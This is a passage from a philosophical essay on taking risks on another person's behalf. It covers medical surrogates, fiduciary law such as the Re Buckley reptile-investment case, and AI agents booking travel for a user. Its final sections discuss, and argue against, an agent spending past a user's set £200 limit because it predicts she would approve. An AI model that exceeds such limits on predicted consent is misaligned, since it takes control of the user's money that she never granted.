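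Suppose that a minimally decent life has a value of 5. The standard treatment would leave a patient at 2 for certain. An experimental one has a 10% chance of bringing her to 10 and a 90% chance of leaving her at 1. The experimental treatment's expected value is 1.9, so a risk-neutral surrogate would narrowly refuse it. With r(p) = p², its value falls to 1.09, so the Risk Principle rules it out by a wider margin. Hecht would permit it because it alone gives her any chance of a decent life.

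We still need Hecht's exception if we think the gamble is permissible and want to keep a cautious default for everyone else. One could reply that choosing the experimental treatment isn't really bold, because if reaching a decent life matters so much, the surrogate should give it a higher value. Adding 5 points for reaching that level raises the treatment's average to 2.4, and a risk-neutral surrogate would then choose it too. But with r(p) = p², the treatment still scores only 1.14, so a surrogate who follows the Risk Principle would refuse it.

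The exception is hard to apply near the threshold. A surrogate could gamble for a patient whose life would otherwise be at 4.9, but not for one at 5.1, though their situations are almost the same. Hecht's condition also sets no minimum chance of success. If the experimental treatment had a one-in-a-million chance of success and would otherwise leave the patient in agony, it would be hard to tell her afterwards that the gamble was for her benefit.

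Other philosophers think that decisions made on behalf of vulnerable people should be more cautious. In *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, Jonker (2020) considers decisions that powerful institutions make for poor people, such as whether a factory should have one emergency exit or two. The owner decides, but the workers could be trapped in a fire. Jonker's first principle is that people who bear a risk should take part in the decision when this is practicable and lets the decision reflect their attitudes to risk. His second, the Vulnerability Veto, applies when they can't take part or their participation would be unreliable. The decision-maker should then choose the option that imposes less risk on the vulnerable, all else being equal.

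Part of Jonker's reason for the veto is that people who depend on a decision-maker may misstate how much risk they accept. A seasonal farm worker may put up with dangerous conditions so that the farmer hires him again, and a village that needs money may play down its worries about a project so that a donor will fund it. Similarly, a patient who once told a research team that she would try anything may have been afraid that they would turn her away. If that is the only evidence of her risk attitude, her surrogate should perhaps treat the attitude as unknown.

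Jonker describes the veto as compatible with Buchak's principle but narrower in scope, and it is also much weaker. The decision-maker must pick the option with the better worst case if both options have the same average effect on well-being, but may pick the other if its average is higher or there is some other reason for it. Treatment 2 has the better average, so the veto doesn't rule it out for the sister. If Treatment 1 meant losing exactly 1.8 years, the averages would be equal and the veto would require Treatment 1 unless there was some other reason to choose Treatment 2.

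Hecht and Jonker disagree less than they seem to, because they have different people in mind. Jonker calls people vulnerable if a setback would push them below the poverty line. Hecht is concerned with people who have only bad options and could rise above the line only through luck. Someone who cares most about keeping people above a decent minimum can be careful with the first group and bold with the second. Jonker's wording leaves room for this, since the chance of a decent life could be one of the other reasons for accepting a worse floor. Knowing that a patient is vulnerable is therefore not enough for a surrogate to decide between caution and boldness, because the decision depends on whether the patient has a tolerable life to lose.

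### Three rules for the same patient

Suppose now that the sister isn't near any such threshold, and a doctor must choose for her without knowing her risk attitude. The doctor knows that similar patients all value the outcomes as she does, but that 70% are risk-neutral and 30% have the risk function r(p) = p². Such figures might come from a survey or a preference predictor, but these are invented for illustration, and neither Buchak nor her critics use this calculation.

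The doctor can work out how bad each mistake would be by comparing the chosen treatment with the one the patient would have preferred, using the patient's own values and risk attitude. Treatment 1 means a certain loss of 2 years. A risk-neutral patient finds Treatment 2 as bad as losing 1.8 years for certain, so giving her Treatment 1 is worse for her by the equivalent of 0.2 years. A cautious patient finds Treatment 2 as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain, so giving her Treatment 2 is worse for her by the equivalent of 1.42 years.

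Multiplying each cost by the share of patients who would bear it gives the expected mismatch cost:

- **Treatment 1:** 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 years
- **Treatment 2:** 0.3 × 1.42 = 0.43 years

The doctor could follow any of three rules. Choosing what the patient would most likely have chosen leads to Treatment 2, because 70% of patients like her would choose it. Minimizing expected mismatch cost leads to Treatment 1. The Risk Principle also leads to Treatment 1 if r(p) = p² is the most risk-averse reasonable attitude.

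The results change if Treatment 1 becomes worse. Suppose it means losing 3.3 years for certain, while Treatment 2 stays the same. Choosing Treatment 1 for a risk-neutral patient now has a mismatch cost of 1.5 years, compared with only 0.12 years for choosing Treatment 2 for a cautious one.

| Certain loss under Treatment 1 | Expected mismatch cost of Treatment 1 | Expected mismatch cost of Treatment 2 | Most likely choice | Least expected mismatch | Risk Principle |
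|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.14 | 0.43 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 3.3 years | 1.05 | 0.04 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 |

In the first row, a doctor who goes by the most likely choice will be right about more patients than one who follows either of the other rules. But the patients she is wrong about mind a great deal, and the ones she is right about would hardly have minded the alternative. The rule has a serious weakness because it counts correct predictions without considering how much each patient minds a wrong one. The accuracy figures for surrogates and preference predictors have the same weakness.

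The Risk Principle does badly in the second row, where cautious patients slightly prefer Treatment 1 and risk-neutral patients strongly prefer Treatment 2. A doctor who follows the principle imposes a mismatch loss of 1.5 years on most patients to spare the others a loss of about six weeks. She would choose the same treatment even if 99% of patients were risk-neutral, as long as the remaining 1% had a reasonable attitude to risk.

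Being careful about mismatches doesn't justify the Risk Principle. Suppose the doctor ignores the 70% and the 30% and only tries to minimize the worst possible mismatch. In the first row, the worst mismatch is 0.2 years under Treatment 1 and 1.42 under Treatment 2, so she chooses Treatment 1. In the second row, it is 1.5 under Treatment 1 and 0.12 under Treatment 2, so she chooses Treatment 2. A defender of Treatment 1 in the second row has to claim that exposing a patient to a risk she would refuse is a different and more serious kind of wrong than taking a good chance away from her. Buchak's argument about justification might support that claim, but Clatterbuck and colleagues question it.

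Minimising the expected mismatch means using the average risk attitude of similar patients. Here the average of the two risk functions is 0.7p + 0.3p², which makes Treatment 2 as bad as a certain loss of 2.29 years. The doctor should therefore choose Treatment 1 if the patient would lose less than that under it, and Treatment 2 if the patient would lose more under Treatment 1. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* mentions a similar proposal for public policy by Scharding (2021), who thinks that a risk to the public is justifiable if it would be acceptable to someone with the population's average risk attitude. Comparing expected mismatches gives a reason to use the average for a single patient as well.

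The calculation assumes that a mismatch of one year matters as much for a cautious patient as for a risk-neutral one, and nothing in either patient's choices shows that it does. The result in the second row is still hard to overturn, because Treatment 1 would have the lower expected loss only if a mismatch were more than about 29 times as serious for cautious patients as for risk-neutral ones. The result in the first row is less secure, because Treatment 2 would have the lower expected loss if a mismatch were more than about three times as serious for risk-neutral patients as for cautious ones.

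The calculation also assumes that overriding a person's caution is bad for her. That is doubtful if, as Buchak believes, caution is only a way of pursuing more years of life. A doctor who cares only about years of life would choose Treatment 2 in both rows, because it has the better average.

A doctor may not need to know precisely how many patients are cautious. Hardly any studies have measured this, so she is unlikely to have even a rough estimate. With a certain loss of 2 years, Treatment 1 has the lower expected mismatch cost as long as more than about 12% of patients are cautious. With a loss of 3.3 years, Treatment 2 has the lower cost unless more than about 93% are. A doctor who knew only that the share was between a fifth and four fifths could decide both cases. She would need better data for a loss of around 2.6 years, where the choice depends on whether more than about half of her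 patients are cautious.

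## Taking risks with another person's money

Someone who manages an incapacitated person's money may have better evidence of her attitude to risk than a doctor would. Forty years of bank and brokerage statements show what risks she took with her own savings. Yet property law gives this evidence less weight than one might expect. A surrogate usually may not put everything a woman owns into a friend's restaurant, even if she herself would have done so while she had capacity and was free to.

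### The reptile business

Miss Buckley, an Englishwoman born in 1931, had dementia after several strokes. In 2010 she had signed a lasting power of attorney, a document appointing her niece to manage her property. Her house sold for £279,000 the next year, and she paid £985 a week for her nursing home. According to the Court of Protection's *The Public Guardian v C* (2013), better known as *Re Buckley*, an official investigator estimated that at least £87,682.53 of her money had gone into a reptile-breeding venture. The niece had taken another £43,317.47 for herself.

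The niece said that the investment in reptiles would return the money plus 20% within two years, and that her aunt loved animals and would be happy with it. The promised profit would have paid for about 18 weeks of nursing care, and the stake itself for about 89 weeks. If the venture would either pay in full or lose everything, a risk-neutral owner would need at least an 83% chance of success to justify investing, and even someone with the bold risk function r(p) = √p would need 69%. The judgment contains no estimate of that chance.

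Judge Denzil Lush revoked the niece's power of attorney. He found that she had invested in her own business, in her own name, without proper advice, and that the investment was far too risky. He also rejected two misconceptions that he thought were common: that attorneys can do whatever they like with the money, and that they can do whatever the owner could or would have done. People are entitled to make unwise decisions with their own money, such as keeping it under the mattress. An attorney can't make unwise decisions for them, whether too cautious or too risky, because an attorney is a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty of loyalty and care, and must act in the owner's best interests.

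For guidance on what attorneys should do instead, Lush turned to investment codes that court staff had once used, and suggested how to update them. Under the old codes, staff were to assume that a new patient over 80 had less than five years to live, unless clear medical evidence showed otherwise. Such a person's money should be safe and quickly available, which in 2013 meant cash deposits within the £85,000 compensation limit, or government bonds for larger sums. If the person already owned other investments, the attorney should gradually sell them.

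This last suggestion is harder to defend than the ruling on the reptiles. A portfolio that someone chose for herself is good evidence of how much risk she accepts, but the codes treat it mainly as something to wind down. They cover whether some risk is acceptable in exchange for a better return, but not what risks the owner used to take. In *Aintree v James*, which the Supreme Court decided later in 2013, Lady Hale stressed the person's own point of view. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act covers money as well as treatment, so her reasoning should give a bold investor's record some weight.

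### Known expectations, or else best interest

American law gives the owner's wishes a more definite place. Section 114 of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law for the states, requires an attorney to follow the owner's reasonable expectations as far as the attorney actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the owner's best interest. The official comment says that the first half reflects a preference for substituted judgment. (The act calls the attorney an "agent", in the old legal sense and not that of an AI agent.)

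What an owner expects of her attorney can differ from what she would have done herself. A woman who gambled with her own savings may expect her son to be careful with them. The act also leaves open how specific an expectation must be. In *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, Whitton (2013) asks whether an attorney needs specific instructions or can rely on the owner's general objectives and values. Whitton was the act's reporter, or lead drafter, so the uncertainty doesn't come merely from careless reading. She suggests that lawyers draft the document so that the attorney follows the owner's directions first, then her general statements, actions and values, and only then her best interest.

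Suppose that Ruth, who is 78, has $400,000 in savings and a pension that covers her living costs. Her son manages her money under a power of attorney. He could put $40,000 of her savings into shares in a new company, which are equally likely to become worth $96,000 or nothing.

Before losing capacity, Ruth told her son in writing to keep a tenth of her savings in new companies, and said she knew she might lose all of that money. He should follow her instruction, because he knows what she expects and it seems reasonable. She can lose $40,000 without giving up anything she needs. If a company he chose with ordinary care fails, the act doesn't make him liable merely because her property lost value. If she had told him to risk all $400,000, he would have to decide whether that was reasonable. The word "unreasonably" in the 2017 guardianship act raises a similar problem.

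Suppose that Ruth never discussed investments, so her son has to act in her best interest. He could buy the same shares, or divide the $40,000 among 20 such companies whose results are independent. The table shows the guaranteed sum each choice is worth to owners who value every dollar equally but have different risk functions.

| Ruth's risk function | One company | Twenty companies |
|---|---|---|
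| r(p) = √p (bold) | $67,900 | $55,400 |
| r(p) = p (risk-neutral) | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| r(p) = p² (cautious) | $24,000 | $42,000 |

Spreading the money reduces the chance of losing everything from one half to about one in a million without lowering the average. All three owners would choose the 20 companies over keeping $40,000 in cash, but the cautious one would refuse the single company. Only the bold owner prefers the single company to the spread, and Ruth's son has no evidence that she is bold. (Real companies often fail together in a recession, so spreading the money would protect her less than this.)

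### Risk across the whole portfolio

The prudent investor rule, which the Uniform Law Commission set out in a model act of 1994, governs how trustees invest property for a trust's beneficiaries. The rule does not forbid any kind of investment outright, and a court considers each one as part of the whole portfolio. A trustee normally has to diversify, and the overall risk must suit the trust's purposes and the beneficiaries' circumstances, such as their need for income or ready cash. The court judges a decision by what the trustee could know at the time, rather than by the result.

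A $2,000 stake in a start-up may therefore be acceptable in a trust that will pay for grandchildren's education in 20 years, and unacceptable in one that must pay for a disabled man's care next month. In English law, the Trustee Act 2000 similarly requires trustees to consider whether investments are suitable and diversified, to review them, and usually to take proper advice. Lush recommended that attorneys comply too, although the Act doesn't expressly apply to them. The Maine Legislature's *§5-914. Agent's duties* keeps the first half of the American rule but goes further by requiring attorneys to meet the standards of care for trustees where the owner's expectations are unknown.

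The prudent investor rule bases acceptable risk mainly on what the money is for. The purpose matters partly because it affects the value of outcomes, since losing money needed for care is worse than losing the same amount from a future inheritance. A friend of Miss Buckley's told the investigator, "She needs every penny." But two widows with the same age, savings and needs would probably get much the same portfolio under the rule, even if one had spent her life playing poker and the other had never bought a lottery ticket. In Thoma's terms, the rule is closer to the required view than to the deferential one, although the required level of caution varies with the beneficiary's circumstances.

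### Gifts and wills

Courts have been more willing to make gifts on an incapacitated person's behalf than to take risks with her investments, even though a gift is certain to leave her poorer. California courts began making such gifts in 1967, in *Estate of Christiansen*, to save tax and expense. The test was whether the owner would have made the gift "as a reasonably prudent man", provided there was no substantial evidence that he intended otherwise. The California Court of Appeal's *Wells Fargo Bank v. Keresey* (1991) points out that nobody had to prove the owner himself would have made the gift. Californian judges called this substituted judgment, meaning that the court substituted its own judgment for the owner's.

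California later put the doctrine into its Probate Code. Before approving a gift, a judge must find that enough will remain for the owner's needs and consider all the relevant circumstances, including how likely the owner would be, "as a reasonably prudent person", to make the gift. The California Legislature's *Probate Code section 2580* includes charities among the possible recipients. Esther, the widow in Whitton and Frolik's example, gave to endangered species. In California, her niece could ask a judge to let the gifts continue if the remaining savings would pay for Esther's care.

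*Wells Fargo* concerned Marcia Hart, who had Alzheimer's disease and whose assets were worth about $13.2 million. Her bank wanted to give her children and some of her grandchildren $670,000 of her money in the first year and $70,000 in each of the next five. It told the trial judge that she would owe no tax on these gifts, but she had already given away nearly $2.5 million, and the appeal judges calculated that she would owe more than $242,000. They sent the case back for the trial judge to decide on the correct facts. They also remarked that the same facts may permit more than one rational substituted judgment, as a defender of Thoma's permissive view would expect.

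English judges used to come closer to substituted judgment when they made a will for someone. From 1982 they imagined the actual patient having a brief lucid interval, with her own affections and dislikes unless these were "beyond reason". If she had never had capacity, they assumed that she would have been "a normal decent person". In the Court of Protection case *In the Matter of P* (2009), usually called *Re P*, Mr Justice Lewison decided that the Mental Capacity Act had ended this approach. He wrote that judges no longer needed the "mental gymnastics" of imagining a lucid interval. They should decide what was in the person's best interests, giving their wishes great weight but no automatic priority.

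A will takes effect after a man's death, so it is odd to ask what will would serve his interests. Lewison answered that many people have an interest in being remembered by their families with affection and as having done "the right thing". This resembles Dworkin's argument about the sailor's boat. Lewison's answer works less well for a man who wanted to disinherit his children and didn't care what they thought of him.

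A later judge, Mr Justice Morgan, brought the two standards closer together. In a passage quoted by 39 Essex Chambers, a group of barristers, he took the provisional view that following the wishes a person *would* have formed can sometimes be in that person's best interests.

Courts can safely be more flexible with gifts and wills than with investments because the owner's care is less at risk. A will distributes only what is left when she dies, and a gift under California law must leave enough for her needs. A failed investment, however, can leave her unable to pay the nursing home.

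### Protection against self-dealing

One explanation for the law's strictness is that surrogates may use the money for themselves. If a niece may do whatever her aunt would have done, she can put her aunt's money into her own business and claim that her aunt would have backed it. *Exploring financial abuse as a feature of family life* reports that Lush dealt with 313 safeguarding applications from the Public Guardian, the official who supervises attorneys, in 2014, up from 185 the year before. People registered about 395,000 new lasting powers in 2014/15, so very few attorneys reach his court. However, relatives may never report much of the abuse.

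But self-dealing alone can't explain the limits on risk. Lush considered the reptiles unsuitable even if they were an investment, as the niece described them. He added that such a speculative investment would be wrong for any fiduciary, even one investing long-term for a younger person, so a bank with no stake in the business would have broken the same rule by making it.

Gifts and wills offer more opportunities for self-dealing than ordinary investments do, because the surrogate is often a relative who hopes to inherit. The extra freedom the law allows with them therefore also seems to count against this explanation, but the law gives that freedom mostly to judges. In England only the court can make a will for someone who lacks capacity, and an attorney needs its approval for anything beyond modest customary gifts. In California a judge holds a hearing first, and *Probate Code section 2583*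 requires the judge to consider whether a beneficiary has abused the owner. Fear of self-dealing thus helps explain who may depart from ordinary prudence, but not how much risk an honest surrogate may take.

The American act treats the two problems separately. An attorney who acts with care for the owner's best interest isn't liable just because he also benefits from a transaction. Ruth could even authorise her son to invest her money in his own company, although the official comment recommends doing this in writing.

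### Proving a risk attitude afterwards

The other explanation is that the owner's wishes are hard to prove. People will probably ask what she would have wanted only if an investment fails. The attorney then has a reason to say that she would have wanted it, and she can no longer contradict him. Whitton describes a similar problem in which a son quickly sells a rental property for less than its market value. He owns it jointly with his father, who always meant it as a gift to him but has now lost capacity. The son's siblings object, and he can't prove what their father expected.

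Even good records can be interpreted in more than one way. If Ruth held only shares at 50, she may have been bold, or she may have had a salary that would cover any losses. Her niece might also mistake what Ruth liked for how much risk she would accept, as Miss Buckley's niece seems to have done. Someone who loves animals could have reason to value a reptile business more highly, but that doesn't show she would risk the money for her nursing fees on one.

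This explains the American rule fairly well. An attorney may follow expectations that he actually knows, and according to the comment, owners should record any that might conflict with an objective view of their interests. An attorney with good evidence of the owner's expectations therefore has more freedom.

It explains English law less well. In *Re P*, Lewison said that a surrogate shouldn't "consciously" make an unwise decision "merely because P would have done so", and Lush relied on this passage in *Re Buckley*. Lewison was assuming that the surrogate knew what the person would have done, so he was objecting to the decision itself, and better proof wouldn't change his answer.

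But a bold decision isn't always unwise. A sensible person could give Ruth's instruction to risk a tenth of her savings, and losing the money wouldn't affect her care. If she lived in England, Lewison's remark wouldn't clearly forbid her son to follow the instruction. Lush's broader statement that attorneys can't simply do what the owner would have done would still make a careful son hesitate, and the investment codes would favour cash deposits.

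## What each standard would require of an AI agent

Miss Buckley had lost capacity by the time her niece invested her savings in reptiles, so nobody could ask her. An AI agent, a system that takes actions for a user with little supervision, can usually ask, because its user normally has capacity. The user can also correct the agent, overrule it or switch it off.

This limits substituted judgment and best interests to decisions that the user's instructions leave open. Doctors have to accept a capable patient's refusal even when they think it is a mistake, and an agent can't claim more authority over a capable user than a doctor has over a patient. If the user has already told the agent what she wants, it also doesn't need to work out what she would have chosen.

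Agents decide a good deal between instructions, though. Suppose Maya tells an AI agent to book her a flight to Lisbon on Friday and then goes into a meeting. She hasn't said whether to save money by changing planes, whether to pay extra for a refundable ticket, or how long to allow at the airport. Each choice risks a little of her money or time, and until the meeting ends the agent is in something like a surrogate's position. Unlike a surrogate, it could interrupt her, so it also has to decide whether each choice is worth interrupting her for.

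### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her risk attitude. The developers of an off-the-shelf tool set or tightly limit its risk attitude, and the user judges the tool by its results.

They base the distinction on human jobs. Attorneys and personal assistants represent their clients, while doctors and travel agents don't. A representative has a special duty to act as the client would, because other people treat the representative's actions as the client's own. If an AI assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in Maya's name is much bolder than she is, her colleagues will get a false idea of her.

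The distinction also depends on Thoma's question of whether a gamble that pays off was still bad for the person in some way. If Maya minds the risk itself, it was, which favours a proxy. If she is cautious only because she wants to get to Lisbon cheaply and on time, a tool may use a riskier method.

These two reasons don't always go together. Maya's colleagues will judge her by how her assistant behaves, so the assistant should imitate her caution even if caution is only a method for her. A travel agent doesn't represent anyone, but still has a reason to be careful with a client who hates risk. It therefore seems better to classify tasks than products, since the same agent may act as a tool and as a representative within a minute. On the human analogy, it acts as a tool when it books Maya's flight, and as a representative when it writes to her hosts in Lisbon to promise that she will arrive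 by noon.

Clatterbuck and colleagues start from Gabriel and colleagues' 2024 definition of a well-aligned assistant as one that benefits the user when she asks and in the way she expects. They take this to involve benefit, control and predictability, and point out that the three can conflict. For example, an investor with full control may choose the safe option every time and retire with much less than she could have had. Best interests is mostly about benefit, and the autonomy behind substituted judgment is mostly about control. Predictability has no real counterpart in either standard, because an unconscious patient doesn't make plans around her surrogate's habits. A user does plan around her agent's habits. If Maya knows that her agent accepts short connections, she can tell it not to when she is travelling to a wedding.

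Developers could make a tool more predictable by publishing its record. For an AI travel agent, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the spread of expenses. This is easier for a tool with a fixed risk profile than for a proxy fitted to one person, because records from other users would tell her little about how her own proxy will act.

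### Seven ways to set the risk attitude

Several designs fall between an agent that fully copies its user's attitude to risk and one that ignores it. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven, from the least developer control to the most. The last column below compares these with the medical and legal standards, which Clatterbuck and colleagues don't do.

| Design | Source of the agent's risk attitude | Closest standard for surrogates |
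|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | a prediction of what this user would do in each situation | substituted judgment, taken literally |
| Deference with guardrails | the user, unless her attitude is unreasonable | substituted judgment with a limit, as in the 2017 guardianship act |
| Partly calibrated default | the developer's starting point, adjusted some way towards the user | best interests with her wishes as one factor, as in the Mental Capacity Act |
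| Demographic calibration | attitudes common among people like her | substituted judgment from statistics, as in a preference predictor |
| Menu of fixed profiles | the user's choice from the developer's list | her own decision, within limits based on best interests |
| Fixed profile for each domain | the developer, depending on the subject and the stakes | best interests, as in the prudent investor rule |
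| One fixed profile | the developer, for everyone | best interests in its generic, reasonable-person form |

Pure deference, like literal substituted judgment, repeats the person's mistakes. If Maya always underestimates the queue at security, an agent that does what it predicts she would do will also allow too little time, and she will miss flights.

Guardrails prevent some of this, but they need a stronger justification for a capable user than for a patient. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial assistant so risk-seeking that it puts everything into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies, and they ask whether it would be responsible to offer one. Maya is free to buy the lottery tickets herself, but refusing to help her is different from stopping her. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a human adviser can't prevent a client from putting all his savings into crypto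 but doesn't have to do it for him. A developer can refuse in the same way without claiming to know Maya's good better than she does. When other people are also at risk, as with a self-driving car whose owner likes to speed, the developer doesn't need an argument about the user's good.

Demographic calibration is the hardest standard to defend for an agent. A hospital might consult statistics about similar patients because the patient can't answer. Because Maya can answer, the agent should treat statistics about people of her age and income as at most a first guess that she can correct.

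The menu looks best to me for most purposes because it gives the user a real decision to make. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an example from the broker Charles Schwab that compares three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. In the conservative portfolio, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. In the aggressive one, it would have grown to about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. An investor can choose between these without knowing what a risk function is. The broker still limits the choice, since none of the portfolios is all shares or all bonds.

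A menu can also steer people. Shares did well over those 44 years, so the table makes taking risks look more attractive than it might after a bad decade. And someone who picks the "moderate" travel agent hasn't said how much risk she accepts in her investments. Developers could offer a separate menu for each domain, but few users would want to fill in a dozen menus before booking a flight.

The more a developer controls the agent's risk attitude, the more responsibility it takes on. Clatterbuck and colleagues borrow the philosopher Sven Nyholm's comparison of two car crashes in 2016. On his assumptions, the driver of a Tesla in autonomous mode was supposed to supervise the car and take over if necessary, so it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. The person in a Google self-driving car had no such role because Google monitored and updated the car, and Google accepted some responsibility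 for that crash. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives every user one fixed profile shares more of the blame for a missed connection than a developer whose agent faithfully copied a reckless user's risk attitude.

What counts as harming the user depends on a long-standing dispute about whether people value caution in itself or use it only as a strategy. If the user values caution in itself, the agent harms her whenever it uses a risk function she doesn't endorse, and the developer's duty of care may require calibrating the agent carefully to each person. If her caution is only a strategy, the agent harms her by causing a loss or exposing her to an unreasonable chance of one. The developer could then meet the duty by testing a few risk profiles thoroughly and telling users the results.

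### When a question is worth asking

An agent of any design will sometimes be unsure how much risk its user accepts. It can then compare the harm of a wrong guess with the inconvenience of asking. The numbers for Maya's booking below are invented, and Clatterbuck and colleagues don't make this calculation.

A connecting flight is £40 cheaper than the direct one, but there is a 10% chance that Maya will miss the connection and lose £300. If she books it, she has a 90% chance of being £40 better off than with the direct flight and a 10% chance of being £260 worse off. If she is risk-neutral, the connecting flight is worth £10 more to her than the direct one. If her risk function is r(p) = p², it is worth £17 less, because −260 + 0.81 × 300 = −17.

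Suppose the agent thinks the two attitudes are equally likely. The expected mismatch costs are:

- **Direct flight:** 0.5 × £10 = £5
- **Connecting flight:** 0.5 × £17 = £8.50

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book the direct flight. A reliable answer would let it avoid the mismatch, so asking is worth up to £5 of Maya's time and irritation. That probably justifies a text message but may not justify calling her out of her meeting.

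The value of asking depends on what the agent already believes. If four users in five were risk-neutral, the connecting flight would be the better default, with an expected mismatch cost of £3.40, so asking would be worth at most that much. Asking would be worth the most, about £6.30, if 37% of users were cautious, because the two flights would then be equally good guesses. Maya's answer may also not match her real attitude. If there were a one-in-ten chance of that, asking would be worth £3.65 instead of £5. But if the stakes were a hundred times as large, asking would be worth £365 even with that chance of error, and the agent should certainly interrupt her.

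An agent doesn't have to ask every time it is uncertain. If it can't tell whether Maya's risk function is p² or p³, it should book the direct flight without asking, since she would want that in either case. Among risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, she would want the direct flight whenever k is above about 1.36. A partly calibrated agent could still choose wrongly. If it starts out risk-neutral and shifts only to a k of 1.2 after a year with a user whose k is 2, it will book the connecting flight, just as it would have at the start.

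General figures about how cautious people are don't settle the default either. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition. Some of those people would be cautious enough to want the direct flight, and others would be only slightly cautious and want the cheaper one. (A developer who followed Buchak's Risk Principle would book the direct flight for everyone whose attitude it didn't know, if r(p) = p² is a reasonable attitude.)

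The agent can also ask afterwards. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after an especially bad result the agent could tell the user how likely that result had been, and ask whether she still wants it to take such risks. Giving the odds helpfully reminds the user that a bad result doesn't prove a bad decision. But someone who has just spent the night in Madrid airport will probably sound more cautious than she usually is. If the agent asks only after failures, it will gradually become too careful, so it should sometimes ask after a gamble has paid off.

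The agent doesn't need to ask before making some bookings. If Maya can cancel the direct flight free of charge for 24 hours, the agent can book it, tell her what the alternative was, and let her change it after her meeting. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Cruzan* preferred the mistake that someone could still correct. That argument is much stronger here, because Maya will be free to correct the mistake in an hour and the delay does her almost no harm.

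An agent may also use one answer for many trips, which makes the question more valuable but harder to word. If Maya's risk function is p² and she considers a single trip, she will refuse the connecting flight. If she considers 25 trips as one gamble, she will slightly prefer to take the connecting flight every time, because she would save £1,000 on fares and could expect to lose about £750 on missed connections. Clatterbuck and colleagues notice the same problem with savings, where a client may be cautious both about each investment and about how much she will have when she retires. Deferring to one of these attitudes can mean overriding the other. An agent that needs a standing rule should therefore describe the whole year to her, rather than ask about Friday's flight and apply the answer 25 times.

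It is unclear whether an artificial agent stands in for the user or for its designers, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. The answer matters because a developer sees far more trips than any user does. Across 10,000 independent bookings like Maya's, the connecting flight would save users about £100,000 in total, with a negligible chance of an overall loss. For the developer, this favours risk neutrality. Maya takes only one flight to Lisbon and may reasonably refuse the gamble, which favours deference. About 1,000 of the 10,000 travellers would end up £260 worse off, and the others' savings would not help them. The developer does have an option that a hospital lacks, because money, unlike years of life, can be transferred between people. It could charge everyone on a connecting flight £30 and refund the £300 to those who miss their connection. Each traveller would then be £10 better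 off for certain, so even the cautious ones would agree to change planes. Without such an arrangement, an agent that acts for Maya should use her attitude to risk, not the developer's.

### Why predicted approval is not permission

Now suppose Maya set a limit of £200, and the only direct flight costs £230. Based on years of bookings, the agent is 95% sure she would approve the extra £30. She is in her meeting, and the agent has her card details.

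Under the law that governs human agents, an agent (someone who acts for another person, the principal) has to interpret the principal's instructions and may do what a reasonable reading of them allows. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies this body of law to AI agents and treats authority as one of four lasting problems in such relationships, along with unequal information, loyalty, and delegation to further agents. It quotes a 2006 restatement of American agency law, according to which "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands."

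A prediction of what Maya wants can help the agent interpret her instructions. If she had asked for "something cheap to Lisbon", the agent could reasonably use her past bookings to decide whether a flight at £230 counted as cheap. But nobody can reasonably read "no more than £200" as permission to spend £230. The agent can infer from the 95% that she would probably give permission if it asked, so it has a good reason to ask.

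If the agent is right, spending the extra £30 gets Maya the flight she would have chosen and saves her an interruption. But she may have a reason for the limit that doesn't show up in her old bookings, such as an employer who won't refund anything above £200. And an agent that is right 95% of the time will spend her money against her wishes about 50 times in 1,000 such purchases. If confidence counted as permission, the agent would also gain more power over her money whenever it became more confident, without her granting that power and perhaps without her noticing.

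Even a perfect prediction wouldn't replace an instruction. Writing about preference predictors, Funer and Hempeler said that an advance directive authorises other people to act, while a prediction only describes what the patient would want. A surrogate has to rely on a prediction because the patient can no longer authorise anything. Maya still can, and by setting a limit she has told the agent which decisions she is keeping for herself.

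People sometimes act on presumed consent, and we don't mind. A neighbour who sees rain coming may take in your washing without phoning first, because you are out, it costs you nothing, and you can hang the washing up again. An agent is in a position closer to the neighbour's if Maya is on a plane with her phone off and the last seat is about to sell out. It would be better for Maya to deal with such cases in advance by telling the agent that it may go 15% over her limit if it can't reach her. The agent then has actual permission and needs to predict only whether the seat will still be there when she lands.

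A prediction about Maya's attitude to risk works like any other prediction about her. If the agent knows she is bold, it has a reason to choose the riskier of two flights under the £200 limit. Her boldness doesn't give it a reason to exceed the limit, because a bold person can still refuse a particular gamble. Similarly, under the American power-of-attorney act, an attorney follows the owner's known expectations only within the powers the owner has granted.

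### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

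The Spec distinguishes between predicted approval and permission. A passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to new information or a chance to think again. It may point out, for instance, that she could regret an angry email. But it shouldn't treat a prediction of what she will conclude as "a decision the user has already made". This partly resembles Makins's proposal to defer to what a patient endorses on reflection, except that the user does the reflecting herself, while a surrogate has to do it for an unconscious patient.

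OpenAI's earlier guidance was similar but less detailed. OpenAI (2025) wanted its assistant to identify which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that a model carrying out tasks should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its side effects.

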